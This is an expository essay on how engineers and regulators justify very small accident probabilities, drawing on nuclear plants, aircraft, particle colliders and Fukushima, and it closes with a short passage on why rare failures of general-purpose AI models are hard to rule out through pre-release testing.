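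This kind of exclusion can create more work than it saves. Under the IAEA guidance, designers must assume that the reactor core might melt, even if their precautions make that very improbable, and design the containment to cope with it. They do not assume serious damage to fuel in the storage pool, but in return they must design the pool so that the fuel stays under water in every relevant condition. They have to rely entirely on prevention there, because they have not designed the containment for melted fuel in the pool.

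The NRC's rule for Yucca Mountain forbids analysts to include very unlikely events in the main assessment, meaning those with an annual probability below one in 100 million. An event at that threshold has a one in 10,000 chance of happening within 10,000 years and about a 1% chance within a million years, the longest period for which the rule limits radiation doses.

### Slicing a risk until it disappears

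All three numerical thresholds apply to one item at a time, and somebody has to decide what counts as one item. For example, analysts might expect a tanker explosion on a road beside a nuclear plant to damage the cooling system once in a million years. This frequency, 10⁻⁶ a year, is ten times a screening threshold of 10⁻⁷. If the analysts then study the road more carefully and distinguish four cargoes and five stretches of road, they might get twenty scenarios with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year each. Each scenario is below the threshold, so the analysts screen out all twenty, even though the road is as dangerous as before.

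This can happen without any cheating. A detailed analysis has more scenarios than a crude one, and each is less probable, so careful analysts may exclude more of the risk.

The aircraft threshold comes from dividing a target accident rate among the failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, accident statistics suggested that aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every ten million flight hours. The safety objective for new aircraft was fewer than one, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Assuming that a large aircraft has 100 such failure conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, all just meeting the limit, would have ten times the intended risk.

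Even the original 100 conditions fit badly with the FAA's wording. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, estimate that all the aircraft of one type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. At the lower figure, that is 150 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit has a 14% chance of occurring in that time, so it may be fair to say it is not anticipated. But 100 such conditions would produce 15 catastrophic failures on average. This is a worst case, because manufacturers can do better than the limit.

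The safety argument is also divided by aircraft type. The FAA aims for no airliner covered by the standard ever to suffer an extremely improbable failure, but it certifies one type at a time, and each manufacturer has to make the argument only for its own aircraft.

One remedy is to add together the probabilities of all scenarios with the same consequence before comparing them with the threshold. Another is to limit the total probability of the scenarios that analysts exclude. If that total may not exceed 10⁻⁷ a year, they can drop two of the twenty tanker scenarios and must deal with the other eighteen. Dividing the road into 200 scenarios would let them drop twenty, but the total probability excluded would be the same.

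### The lottery paradox

The lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961, is a similar problem. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. If a probability of 99.9% is enough to accept a belief, it is reasonable to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together, those beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

The paradox arises from combining two rules that both look sensible. The first is to accept any statement whose probability is high enough. The second is that someone who accepts two statements should also accept that both are true. Some philosophers keep the first rule and give up the second, so a person may believe of each ticket that it will lose without believing that all of them will lose.

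The conclusion that a reactor is safe depends on all the exclusions being right, so high confidence in each one separately isn't enough. If an operator excludes 1,000 scenarios with 99.9% confidence in each exclusion, and errors are independent, the chance that every exclusion is right is only about 37%.

The comparison with a lottery is not exact, because one ticket has to win, whereas it is possible that none of the excluded scenarios will ever occur. The operator can therefore believe that none will occur without contradiction. Whether that belief is reasonable depends on the total doubt, which has to be calculated by adding up the doubts about each exclusion.

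### Whether any risk is small enough to ignore

The *de minimis* principle holds that people may ignore a sufficiently small risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that it has no place in rational decision-making.

Setting a threshold for negligible probability is difficult, and the objections here to three proposals draw on earlier work by the philosopher Martin Peterson. One proposal is to ignore a man-made risk that is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind, but some natural risks, such as that from radioactive radon gas, are serious. Another is to ignore harm that nobody could ever detect. If a chemical raises the chance of death from almost nothing to 0.5%, doctors can identify its victims, but if it raises the chance from 10% to 10.5%, they can't tell its victims from the other people who die. Under this proposal, only the second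 risk would be ignored, although the added risk is the same in both cases. A third is to ignore any risk below a fixed number, but the choice of number is arbitrary. It is hard to see why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million but not one that is 0.001% higher.

Peterson thinks the limit is vague, like the limit of "tall", but that some risks, such as a lifetime risk of one in a trillion, are clearly below it. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk is below the limit depends on how many people bear it. In a population of 10²⁰, a risk of one in a trillion would kill about 100 million people.

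So the threshold has to depend on the context, which leads to their main argument. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one in a million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that anyone will die is about one in a thousand, so the council ignores the risk and allows the chemical. If 5,000 such towns ignore the risk for the same reason, five million people are exposed, and the chance of at least one death is over 99%.

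Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that nobody can properly make the obvious correction, which is to consider the whole population at once. A regulator would have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect and the other chemicals that later regulators will approve. Applying the principle correctly would therefore take a larger analysis than the one it was supposed to spare people with limited time and knowledge.

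They also object to ignoring small risks completely. If two playground paints are identical except that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition, anyone who ignores that risk has to call the paints equally good, although one is plainly better. By the same reasoning, the fact that analysts have screened out a scenario is no reason to refuse a free or very cheap precaution against it.

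Terje Aven and Seif, who defend the principle, replied that it is useful for handling risk in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) answers them. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, defends a version that identifies the risks people may ignore by how abnormal an event would be, meaning roughly how much it would call for a special explanation, rather than by its probability. This version avoids the lottery paradox because a particular ticket's win needs no special explanation, however many tickets there are, so nobody may dismiss it as abnormal. *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2023) makes three objections to this version, and Smith's reply, *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, offers some possible modifications.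 An engineer who adopted Smith's version would still need to know how often abnormal events happen, because some events that call for an explanation, such as burst pipes, happen every year.

The best defence of excluding scenarios is that no analysis could finish otherwise. A system of 100 components, each either working or failed, has about 10³⁰ possible states, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need 40 trillion years. An analyst who considers at most two failures at a time has only 5,051 states to check.

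Lundgren and Stefánsson's main argument concerns thresholds that people apply separately to each part of a larger risk, so it does not refute this defence. An analyst can leave out almost all of the 10³⁰ combinations and still estimate their total probability. Estimating that total is also a much smaller task than the one they consider impossible, because a safety case covers one system for a limited period. Their objection has more force against a regulator who licenses many plants and never adds up what the operators have excluded.

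### A system built to survive two faults

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a system designed to survive any two faults, with good evidence that this would be enough for any expected mission. More than two faults might still occur, and the safety argument has a gap because it covers only the cases of no faults, one fault and two faults.

The analysts could fill the gap by assuming that there will never be more than two faults and attaching a probability to that assumption. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to record a "defeater", a stated reason why the argument may be wrong. A defeater that the analysts cannot remove but knowingly accept becomes a "residual doubt". Recording the concern this way makes it more visible than an assumption would, and the analysts must then show that the risk is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby define risk as the likelihood of the event combined with its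 worst possible consequences.

Suppose a system has 100 components and each has a one in 10,000 chance of failing during a mission. The chance that three particular components will fail is 10⁻¹², which seems negligible, but there are 161,700 ways to choose three. The chance that at least three will fail is therefore about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. The analysts can compare this single figure with their threshold, so dividing the failures into narrower scenarios no longer affects the result.

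The figure holds only if the components fail independently. If a lightning strike or a maintenance error disables three components on one mission in a million, the total rises sevenfold, to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. Analysts who listed only combinations of independent failures would miss most of the risk.

For a case with many residual doubts, Bloomfield and Rushby propose grading them:

- A *significant* doubt poses a risk above the threshold by itself. The analysts cannot accept it and must remove it or reduce the risk.
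- A *minor* doubt is below the threshold by itself, but many such doubts could exceed it together. The analysts have to count them and keep the total under control.
- *Negligible* doubts remain below the threshold even when analysts add together all those of a similar kind.

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of minor doubts comes from software tools that check a program for possible errors. When the tools raise alarms they cannot settle automatically, human reviewers dismiss the ones they believe to be false. A reviewer may occasionally dismiss a real bug. Each bug might cause trouble very rarely, but together they could do so unacceptably often. Bloomfield and Rushby write of such doubts that "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". Warnings about programming style could be negligible even in large numbers.

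The twenty tanker scenarios would count as minor under this scheme. Their total of 10⁻⁶ a year is ten times the threshold, so the operator could not accept them all.

One weakness of the scheme is that analysts total the doubts separately for each class. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby call a class of minor risks "manageable" if the number and cumulative severity of its risks stay below the threshold. Ten classes could each fall just below the threshold but together total nearly ten times as much, which repeats the slicing problem at a higher level. Applying the threshold to the sum over all classes would prevent this and fit their rule for adding up doubts. For now, they leave the choice of threshold and the grading to the best efforts of experts.

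### Indefeasibility

Another approach is to ask whether anything could overturn the reasons for an exclusion. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes this standard from epistemology and illustrates it with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes it. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If she learned that it had stopped, she would lose her reason for the belief.

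A justified belief is indefeasible if no such defeater exists. Since nobody can know that for certain, Rushby uses a practical version, in which reviewers cannot imagine any new information that would change their evaluation. A belief can be highly probable without meeting this standard. Before the draw in a lottery with a billion tickets, nobody could hold an indefeasible belief that ticket 1 will lose, because it is easy to imagine the news that ticket 1 has won. But a reviewer who has inspected the fuel pool and answered every credible objection could accept that a broken pipe will not drain it.

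This doesn't remove the need for thresholds. Rushby distinguishes evidence that is limited in amount, such as a finite number of tests, from evidence with something fundamentally wrong, such as tests of a different version of the software. Analysts must eliminate every defect of the second kind, but evidence of the first kind only has to cross a threshold. Chance events also require a threshold, because no investigation can establish that an aircraft will never crash into the plant. Reviewers can seek an indefeasible argument that the probability of a crash is below 10⁻⁷ a year, but they still have to decide whether 10⁻⁷ is acceptable. A separate difficulty is justifying so small a number when the calculation itself may contain a mistake.

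Critics object that nobody can think of every "unknown unknown". Rushby replies that completeness should be a claim in its own right. An argument that deals with ten hazards should include the claim that these are the only hazards, supported by evidence about how the analysts searched, how diligently they did it and how well the method has worked before. Some doubt remains, but reviewers can see where it lies and judge the evidence for completeness.

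Some philosophers think that such lists can never be complete, even in physics. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in temperature, unless something rigid encases part of it, or someone is hammering one end flat, and so on without end. Rushby concedes this in principle, but still prefers a definite list of assumptions, which reviewers can challenge, to an argument that allows for other, unnamed assumptions.

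Rushby expects analysts with a well-developed case to dismiss most new doubts quickly, because they will have recorded their answers to earlier doubts and can reuse them. He therefore disagrees with another objection, that reviewers could raise far-fetched doubts forever.

Rushby hopes the criterion would lead reviewers to reject cases like those behind the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX. For the 737 MAX, a suitable defeater would have been that the simulator tests left out the other alarms. An engineer who knew the warning systems could have raised it before the first crash. But it is easier to name a defeater after an accident than before one, and Rushby reports no trial in which reviewers using the criterion found more defeaters than other reviewers did.

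## Why very small probabilities are hard to defend

Reviewers who have no objections left to an argument must still decide whether to believe a probability such as 10⁻⁷ a year or 10⁻⁹ an hour. Nobody can measure a probability that small by observing a single new system, so the number has to come from tests, calculations or records of much more common events.

### How far testing can go

The trip system needed about 4,600 tests without a failure to support a pfd of 0.001 with 99% confidence. For any small pfd *p*, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row is close to e^(−*pn*), which falls to 1% when *pn* is about 4.6. Supporting a pfd of *p* with 99% confidence therefore takes about 4.6/*p* tests, and a pfd ten times smaller takes ten times as many.

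A flight-control computer works continuously, so engineers give its failure rate per hour. If the rate is a constant *λ*, the chance of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−*λt*). Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ an hour therefore takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a computer with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but developers can rarely test more than ten because such systems are so expensive.

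There are good reasons to ask for such a low rate. Even at 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of one such failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

An assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will run for another *t* hours without one. To give even odds on a billion failure-free hours, the assessor has to watch a billion hours of failure-free operation first. Anyone who reaches a much stronger conclusion from a short test must have believed most of it beforehand.

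Self-driving cars show how much the starting belief matters. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. Under a standard calculation, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to give 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) reports that 69 million miles would be enough for an assessor who was already 90% sure that the cars were a hundred times safer than people, while an assessor who was only 10% sure would need 476 million.

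The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so finding and repairing faults leaves the rare ones behind and doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs. They estimated that one program would have met the aircraft target after 23 bugs were removed, but that finding the last of them would have taken 340,000 years.

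Simulation can be much faster than real operation, especially for a system that faces only a few demands a year. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long test runs feasible, and denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. But as the runs get longer, doubts about the simulator and the test oracle matter more than the number of tests.

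### When the argument may be wrong

Analysts who cannot test for a rare event usually calculate its probability, and a calculation can contain a mistake. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the law of total probability to this problem, treating the soundness of the argument as the assumption that may be false.

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose it puts that at one in a billion, and the argument looks solid, with a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would still be unlikely if the argument were flawed, again at one in a thousand. Then

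P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

This is a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw. To get the second term down to one in a billion, the analysts would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to one in a million.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three groups. The scientific theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it may leave something out, or the calculations may contain a mistake. As evidence of how common mistakes are, they cite a study of biomedical journals, which estimated that between one and ten papers in a thousand would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even though a wrong dose can kill a patient, hospital staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

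These comparisons are loose, because a team that has checked a safety analysis several times should do better than a busy ward, and many errors don't affect the conclusion. But experts on the same system can differ enormously about its risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts that after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the official inquiry that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

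An estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported is therefore fair for an estimate of 30% but not for one this small. Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning may be flawed, but calculate that even a reader who thinks a flaw 90% likely should raise the estimate from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷.

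### The collider safety reports

Ord and colleagues tested their method on particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State would create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been striking the Moon and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies, without destroying them. One analysis based on this argument put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year of operation.

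That analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to notice, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected the argument and estimated an even lower risk, below 10⁻¹² a year. Ord and colleagues use this episode to show that experts can overlook a significant flaw. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so we shouldn't assume the worst whenever someone finds a mistake.

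Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the planet. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the collider's defenders changed their argument several times. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001, two teams showed that this one might. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate at once, but a leading expert questioned the theory of evaporation the next year. In 2008, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a new argument that did not depend on evaporation alone.

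Johnson adds that it was hard to find a disinterested expert. All five members of CERN's safety group worked in its theory division, and about half of the world's particle physicists use the laboratory. Engineering reviews were also fallible. One of the collider's magnets exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four reviews had failed to catch the mistake.

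Ord and colleagues calculated how small the remaining doubt would have to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion people were at risk, the probability of disaster could be no more than about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and they wanted more analysis before the collider ran. It has since run for years without a disaster, but that would be the expected result whether the risk were one in a million or zero.

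### Choosing the probability of harm if the argument is flawed

Ord and colleagues concede that we have "very little idea" of what this probability should be. Setting it to 1 gives the worst-case bound *x* + *y* − *xy*, which is too pessimistic for most decisions.

A more reasonable starting point is what a well-informed person would have believed if nobody had made the argument. Finding a flaw in the argument removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't create a reason for alarm. For a trip system, the assessor can look at how similar systems have performed. Ord and colleagues use the example of dropping a pencil to answer the complaint that their method would forbid everything. There is no plausible way that dropping it could end the world, and they point out that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Price considers a similar complaint, known as "Pascal's mugging", in which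 someone demands action by describing an enormous but very improbable harm. His answer is to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern.

The effect of a possible flaw also depends on what kind of flaw it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of flaws are harmless and leave the risk at one in a billion, 9% raise it to one in a million, and the last 1% make the argument worthless, so that the assessor would put the risk at one in a hundred. The average risk from a flawed argument is then about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the worst 1% of flaws. Searching for mistakes that would invalidate the whole argument could therefore reduce that figure far more than looking for typing errors.

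A second argument can limit the damage if the first one fails. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes would decay, that any that did not decay could not lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers a failure of the one before. However, because the same team produced all three, one misunderstanding could affect them all, so they offer less protection than arguments from unrelated teams would.

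Often an assessor can only give a range. If the reported risk is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of harm given a flaw is anywhere from one in a million to one in a hundred, then the overall risk is between 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Even the low end of that range is above the reported risk.

### Multiplying small numbers

Sizewell B needed the probability of its main protection system and its backup both failing to be 10⁻⁷ per demand. Their separate targets of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ give that figure if the two fail independently. But if one demand in a million also involved something that disabled both, such as a fire or a mistake in the engineering study that both design teams used, the probability of losing both would rise to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the target. A later British reactor design, the UK EPR, required 10⁻⁹, and the probability of the same shared failure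 would be a thousand times that.

Software developers have tried to make failures independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. The vote fails when at least two are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 × 10⁻¹², if they fail independently. At one run a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ an hour. Without the assumption of independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. The assumption alone can therefore lower the estimate by a factor of a million.

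Tests are unlikely to reveal that versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. In 100 years of testing, the versions would produce about 26 separate failures, and there is a 92% chance that no two would happen together. The testers might easily conclude that the versions were independent and claim a failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour, when the true rate was over 300 times higher.

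Experiments on less reliable programs, where shared failures are common enough to count, have found that different versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than would be expected if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% level.

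Littlewood and Strigini explain why separately developed versions of a program can fail together even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails once in a thousand runs. If their failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million runs. They actually do so once in 10,000, because whenever one fails, the other is facing the same hard input and has a one-in-ten chance of failing too. Using two versions still reduces failures tenfold, which may well be worth the cost, but multiplying their failure rates suggests a thousandfold reduction.

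### Fukushima

Natural hazards have a longer record than new software, but the record may still be too short. The reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's Pacific coast, received their licences between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that no tsunami would exceed 3.1 metres. This was the height of the wave that reached a port 40 kilometres away after the Chilean earthquake of 1960, according to the interim report of the Japanese government's Investigation Committee.

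In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights. The method used historical tsunamis with fairly reliable traces and left out prehistoric ones. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), applied it and raised the design height to 5.7 metres, and later to 6.1.

Several warnings suggested that this might be too low. In 2002 a government research body said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the ocean trench off that coast, as TEPCO later acknowledged. In 2006 the regulator and several power companies held a study session on tsunamis. A 14-metre wave could flood the turbine buildings and disable power equipment, according to a paper from that session reported in The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012).

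TEPCO made its own higher estimates in 2008. Its analysts took a model of an earthquake farther north, moved it to the sea off Fukushima and got a wave of more than 15 metres. A model of the Jogan tsunami of the year 869 gave more than 9 metres. TEPCO did not strengthen the plant's defences. It regarded the first result as hypothetical, because the analysts had moved the earthquake, and the second as unreliable, because researchers had not finished the model. It asked the civil engineers' society to study both questions further, according to a timeline in Nuclear Engineering International. The regulator saw calculations in 2009 and March 2011 and did not demand construction work.

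TEPCO's reasons cast doubt on the high estimates but did not support the low one. Suppose the company had given the 15-metre estimate only a 10% chance of being right, and had expected such a wave about once in a thousand years if it was. The risk would then have been one in 10,000 a year, a thousand times the US screening threshold for hazards near nuclear plants.

On 11 March 2011 a great earthquake sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* reports flood marks 14 to 15 metres above the reference level and water 4 to 5 metres deep around most of the seaward side of the main buildings. The flood disabled many safety functions at once, and reactor cores melted. TEPCO had no plan for losing power at several reactors at the same time and no manual for restoring instruments without power.

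If a wave of that size comes once in a thousand years on average, there is a 90% chance that a century of records contains none, and a 4% chance that one hits a plant during 40 years of operation. The 869 tsunami was in the historical record, but with too little detail for the official method. According to the committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report*, the database behind Japan's probability estimates did not include poorly recorded earthquakes and tsunamis. Rare cases were given labels such as "residual risk", and nobody examined them further.

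Officials called the wave "beyond assumptions". The committee noted that this can mean either that nobody could have predicted an event or that somebody had set a cutoff to exclude events with a low estimated probability. It concluded that the second meaning applied here, but thought the government's decisions had been reasonable to some extent by the normal logic of administration. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, is more critical of the company. Drawing on later criminal proceedings, Okuyama argues that its managers put off tsunami measures and that managers should not ignore engineers' technical judgement without a valid reason.

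The committee wanted Japan to prepare for disasters of this scale regardless of their probability. Nobody could do this for every imaginable disaster. But some of the missing precautions, such as written procedures for a total loss of power, did not depend on settling how high the wave might be.

### Scenarios nobody listed

TEPCO's engineers had calculated the wave before it came. Other failures come from something that was never in the analysis.

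In 1954 the United States tested a nuclear device, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15, and fallout fatally irradiated a man on a Japanese fishing boat. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. A colleague could in principle have pointed this out. When Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, no colleague could have corrected him, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay produces heat.

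The total probability of the listed scenarios leaves out any that the analysts missed. If the list totals 10⁻⁹ a year and one unlisted scenario has a probability of 10⁻⁷ a year, the true total is 101 times the calculated one. Past surprises give a very rough idea of how much probability the list leaves out. If 50 similar plants have each run for 20 years without a serious accident from an unlisted cause, the operator can be 95% confident that such accidents happen less than about once in 330 plant-years, but that limit is still far above one in ten million a year.

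Ord and colleagues suggest some ways to find what is missing from an analysis. A model that predicts rare disasters may also predict smaller, more common events, which analysts can compare with experience. Other teams can repeat the analysis independently, and a red team can try to show that the danger is real. These checks would have had a fair chance of catching the lithium-7 error, but they could not have revealed the radioactivity missing from Kelvin's calculation.

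### What physical theory can exclude

A very small probability is hard to defend when the reasoning behind it is long and uncertain, but it can be credible if it follows from a few facts that people can check. For example, lottery organisers know the chance that a given ticket will win, even when it is below one in a million, because they designed the draw to make every ticket equally likely and can inspect the equipment.

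A physical argument can be equally simple, such as the argument that a broken pipe cannot drain the fuel pool. It is much weaker when it depends on a complicated model or an untested theory. Energy was conserved in the Castle Bravo explosion, but the bomb's designers were wrong about which materials would release it. CERN relied on the evaporation of black holes, which follows from respected theories but had not been observed at the time. An argument based on observed stars has better support, although it also needs a model of how black holes behave inside a star.

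### Claiming that there are no faults

Engineers who review code, simplify a design or prove a program correct are trying to remove every fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that such work is evidence that the software may be perfect, meaning free of faults that could cause the failure in question, but not direct evidence that it fails at some tiny rate such as 10⁻⁹ an hour. If a program has a fault, its failure rate depends on how often the fault is triggered, and good working practices don't show how often that happens.

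Confidence that a program has no faults is also more useful over long periods than confidence that its failure rate is low. An assessor who is 99% sure that a program has no faults can be at least 99% sure that it will never cause a failure, however long the fleet flies. A program known to fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour has about a 90% chance of running for 100 million hours without failure, but almost no chance of doing so for 10 billion.

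If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is perfect, the remaining 1% of doubt still affects the probability that it fails on the next demand. If a faulty version could fail on one demand in a thousand, the assessor would need to be 99.9999% sure that the program was perfect to claim a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on that demand.

A possibly perfect backup also helps with the problem of independence. Suppose the main system fails on one demand in a thousand, and there is a 1% chance that a simple backup has any fault. Both can fail together only if the main system fails and the backup has a fault. Whether the backup has a fault does not vary from one demand to the next, so a hard demand cannot make a fault more likely. The assessor can therefore multiply the two figures to get a probability of at most one in 100,000 that both fail on a given demand. The assessor's opinions about the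 two systems may still be linked, for instance if the same doubtful study supports both.

Some programs are small enough for a claim of perfection to be plausible. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they knew of no examples yet. By 2011 they found that the tools had improved but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property was false. A proof also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For example, the inertial unit on Ariane 5 shut itself down as its specification required.

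### The safety record of airliners

Airliners have reached very low accident rates despite these obstacles. Price roughly estimates that there are 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident in ten million flights. Even if aircraft systems caused all of those accidents, and each aircraft had 100 failure conditions that could cause one, each condition would occur about once in a billion flights. So the regulators' target for a single failure condition is evidently achievable, and the fleet as a whole seems close to it.

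The fleet's average accident rate is a poor guide to the safety of a new design, because most flights use types that have been in service for years. Suppose a new type made one in every thousand flights and crashed once in every 100,000 of them. It would be a hundred times as dangerous as the average, but would raise the overall accident rate by only about a tenth.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2023) point out in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* that operators continue to find and fix dangerous flaws in approved aircraft, and that some new airliner and reactor designs have proved less safe than their approval implied. The low accident rate therefore results partly from monitoring and repair after approval, which a new design has not yet had.

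A run of successful designs is only modest evidence that the next one will succeed. If an assessor starts with no opinion about a development method and sees it succeed *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes that is about 95%, and the remaining 5% doubt is far too large to support a claim of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini, who use this formula, think it is probably optimistic because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones.

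Manufacturers try to keep each new model similar to the last by changing as little as possible. This is sensible, but nobody has a reliable way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The 737 MAX came from a family of aircraft with decades of service, and the function that contributed to both crashes was a small part of the new model. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini recommend that developers of other critical systems copy aviation's strict monitoring and stop treating an approved safety claim as certain.

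## General-purpose AI models: arguing from tests to unknown uses

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no fixed use. People ask them to write poems, repair software and explain blood tests. A developer who wants to release a new model therefore has to argue from tests that it will be safe in uses nobody has thought of yet. By contrast, the manufacturer of a new airliner can start from decades of flight records, because the airliner does the same job as earlier ones.

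### Why the usage profile is hard to state

Records of how people used the previous model are an obvious starting point for predicting how they will use a new one, but they omit the tasks that only a more capable model attracts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists other things that can change the mix of conversations, such as new applications, world events and the time of year. In the paper's data from OpenAI, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during the life of one model than between one model and the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions.

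Tools added after release can make the same mistake more serious. If a model can only write text, the user can delete a rash email it drafts. Once the user connects the model to an email account, it can send the email itself. Each new tool also creates a class of demand that the developer may never have tested.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. The table shows the effect of this difference for a model that receives a billion requests a day.

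| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Chance of seeing it in 1 million tests | Average number of cases a day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 10% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1 |

If a developer runs a million tests without a failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. For a model that receives a billion queries a day, that rate would still allow 3,000 failures a day. To show that failures occur less than once a day on average, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, all typical of what users will ask. The acceptable rate depends on how harmful the failure is, since a hundred rude answers a day might be acceptable but a hundred useful answers about making a nerve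 agent would not be.

### Extrapolating from a small sample

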